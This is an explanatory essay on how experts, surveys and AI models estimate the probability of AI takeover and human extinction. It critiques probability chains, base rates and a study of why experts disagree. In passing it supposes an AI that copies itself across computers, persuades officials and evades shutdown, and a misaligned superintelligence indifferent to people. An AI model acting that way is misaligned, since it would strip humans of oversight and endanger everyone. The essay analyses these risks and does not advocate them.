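A survey about policy is even less informative about probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could reasonably favour that even if they thought the chance of extinction was only 1 percent.

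None of these surveys includes a question about what would happen to people after a takeover. A survey would need three separate questions to measure this: how likely a takeover is, what share of people would die in one, and how likely it is that everyone would die.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed AI Impacts' question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 percent, and the answers varied much less than those of human experts. The models learned from human writing, which includes many discussions of AI risk and reports on the same surveys, so their answers are not independent support for the experts' number.

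### The public estimates of 2026

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from current models low. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period correctly in the article, but the summary at the top says "this decade", which would leave only about four years.

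Unlike AI Impacts' question, Hubinger's estimate is explicitly about extinction. It isn't conditional on a takeover, so what it implies about the chance of one depends on how deadly takeovers would be. If takeover were the only route to extinction, a 10 percent chance of extinction would require a 40 percent chance of takeover under Greenblatt's 25 percent figure, but only a 10 percent chance if every takeover killed everyone. Greenblatt also counts deaths for 300 years after a takeover, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction within ten years. Someone who accepted both numbers would therefore have to think a takeover in the next few years more likely than not, or close to it.

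Other public estimates concern different events and periods:

| Person | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Next decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None given | About 50% |
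| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A catastrophic outcome | None given | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | "Doom" | None given | About 20% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | None given | 99.99% |

The last three come from Axios, which also quotes AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton made his comment to the BBC, adding that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. He has also described such numbers as gut feelings.

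Several of these people chose 10 percent, but they may not have reached it independently. Hubinger's number was already in the news when Hinton called the same figure reasonable. Ten percent is also a natural choice for someone who thinks an event is unlikely but too likely to ignore. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Nanda calling his own estimate "ridiculously high".

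Nanda and Irving gave their estimates in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges its interviewees are not representative, because it found them through its own contacts, many work on safety, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

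Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano's warning from the same month of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline makes this easy to mistake for an estimate of extinction, but the quoted words don't mention extinction.

### Chains of steps and many routes

Some arguments divide a catastrophe into steps that must all happen. If there are six steps and each is 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the catastrophe has a 26 percent chance. The result can depend on how the writer divides the argument. Splitting one step in two and giving each half 80 percent would lower the total to 21 percent, even with no new evidence about AI.

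People can also forget to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. An AI that has already copied itself to thousands of computers and persuaded officials to help has shown that it is very capable, so it is more likely to evade every attempt to shut it down than it may seem when that step is considered alone.

Other arguments rely on many routes to the same outcome, any one of which would be enough. If five independent routes each have a 20 percent chance of leading to that outcome, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent. But if all five require an AI that is indifferent to people, and the chance of that is 20 percent, the combined chance can't be more than 20 percent.

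Soares's argument is of this type. He gives several reasons why an indifferent AI would kill people, and together they make it hard to see how anyone would survive. But they don't make it more likely that the AI would be indifferent, which is what he and Christiano mostly disagree about.

### AI Survival Stories

Most estimates begin by asking how humanity might be destroyed. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne ask how it might survive. They start from an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which could happen in four ways:

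- Scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- Extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Some systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of their chances of failing. That comes to 6 percent if each has a 50 percent chance of working, and 66 percent if each has a 10 percent chance.

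As with other chains of probabilities, each estimate has to assume that the earlier ways of avoiding destruction have failed. Suppose scientific obstacles have an even chance of stopping AI. If they don't, progress may be so fast that the chance of failure is 80 percent for a ban, 70 percent for developers' attempts to give AI safe goals, and 80 percent for oversight. The chance of destruction is then 22 percent. It would be 6 percent if each of the four had an even chance of working, regardless of the others.

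A list like this also shows what a person's optimism depends on. The philosophers argue that each way of surviving faces its own difficulties and calls for a different response. Someone who expects a ban to save humanity has reason to work on treaties, while someone who expects oversight to do so should want better ways of detecting dangerous systems.

Whether a takeover that spares humans counts as destruction in this scheme depends on what "destroy" means. If it means killing everyone, an AI that seized power and cared slightly about people would fit the third way. If it includes permanent disempowerment, the same outcome would count as destruction. Anyone who uses the four ways to calculate a probability has to choose a definition first, or the result will be as ambiguous as AI Impacts' median.

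### What counts as the default

People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about which outcome to expect where it is inconclusive. RAND's researchers started from the hypothesis that AI was not conclusively an extinction threat, so they counted a lack of convincing extinction scenarios in favour of survival. Soares starts from a superintelligence that doesn't care about people, so he treats the lack of a convincing reason for it to spare them as evidence that they would die. Greenblatt also takes death as the default, but thinks a very weak motive to spare people could override it.

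*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks for a separate argument at each stage. An AI could become very capable without gaining power over the world, and it could gain power without killing everyone. Anyone who predicts a permanent catastrophe should explain why neither safeguards nor a later recovery would prevent it. This is a good standard for claims of survival as well as extinction. Past recoveries from disasters give little reason to expect another once an AI controls every army and power station.

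The choice of default can also affect people's impressions when the numbers are identical. "Humanity has four chances to survive, each of 10 percent" sounds somewhat hopeful. "Four things would have to go wrong, each with a probability of 90 percent" sounds like a demanding list of conditions for disaster, though both descriptions give a 66 percent chance of destruction.

### Detailed stories

An event can't be less likely than one particular way for it to happen, but people often judge it to be when that way makes a good story. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking professional forecasters about a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break down. They gave higher estimates than forecasters who were asked about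 a breakdown for any reason.

Stories about AI can have the same effect. A story in which an AI designs a virus, tricks a laboratory into making it and hides in a data centre until everyone is dead may feel more likely than the simple claim that AI will kill everyone. But each added detail makes the story less likely to come true exactly as told. Stories in which humans survive have the same problem. For aliens to rescue humanity, several things that may each be plausible would all have to happen: an AI would have to store people's minds, meet aliens, find some who wanted humans and agree on a price with them.

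People can also make the opposite mistake of ruling out an outcome because they can't tell a convincing story about it. The Existential Risk Observatory criticised RAND for this. A forecaster can reduce both errors by first estimating the probability of the broad outcome, then dividing that probability among specific stories and leaving some for ways nobody has thought of.

### Historical comparisons

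The same history can support very different estimates, depending on which events a person thinks are comparable. A simple way to estimate an event's probability from past cases is to add one to the number of times it happened, add two to the number of cases, and divide the first total by the second. Suppose someone lists 200 major inventions and finds that none of them wiped out humanity. The rule gives the next invention a 1 in 202 chance of doing so, or about half a percent. Someone else might list 12 animal species that lived on land humans wanted and find that seven died out. The rule then gives the next such species an 8 in 14 chance of dying out, or 57 percent.

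The rule doesn't determine whether superintelligence is more like an invention or a competing species. Human history also can't include a case of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to record it. A long record of survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though it suggests that ordinary inventions are not very likely to cause extinction.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses interviews in which LeCun and Yampolskiy draw opposite conclusions from past technology. LeCun argues that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies, and he expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block unwanted email. Yampolskiy says that people can recover from a cybersecurity failure but not from extinction. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it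 would require extremely complex software to run without a single error for a century or more.

LeCun's examples come from cases where people had time to respond to the first failures. They would be relevant if early AI systems tried to seize power and failed, but much less so if the first serious attempt succeeded. Yampolskiy's comparison may support too strong a conclusion, since many complex systems work well enough despite errors. It also concerns only whether people could keep control of an AI, not whether an AI that escaped their control would kill them.

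### Why They Disagree

Koçak and colleagues asked whether experts disagree about AI because they have different values or because they expect different outcomes. They used three language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and March 2026. Two models worked separately on each task, and the third compared their answers with the source and produced a final version.

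The models broke every argument into its premises and sorted the premises into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and judgements about what is desirable. For 76 percent of the conclusions, the models had to add at least one premise the speaker had left unstated. The researchers then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, even if the two speakers had never met. In 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other.

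For each contradiction, the models looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. The researchers compared these with how often each type of premise appeared in the arguments:

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
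| What is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers mentioned current facts most often but disagreed about them relatively little. They disagreed mostly about what AI would do and why. The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no room for humans. Optimists most often replied that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how gradually AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

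This is mildly encouraging, since evidence can in principle settle a disagreement about causes or forecasts, though it may not do so quickly. Koçak and colleagues point to an earlier project in which experts with opposing views worked together for months and hardly moved towards agreement. Experts can be far apart even on a question with a clear answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025, a quarter of an expert panel gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 percent.

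The study's podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the arguments they give in public may not be why they hold their views. Language models did most of the analysis, including reconstructing unstated premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objections to 196 of them, but this check did not test how well the models had classified the disagreements.

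The results are also about existential risk in general, so they may not hold for what would happen after a takeover. Greenblatt and the reader who gave only a 15 percent chance of a motive disagree mainly about causes, such as whether training would make an AI care about people. But no experiment on AI could settle whether uploads, or a few people in a zoo, count as human survival.
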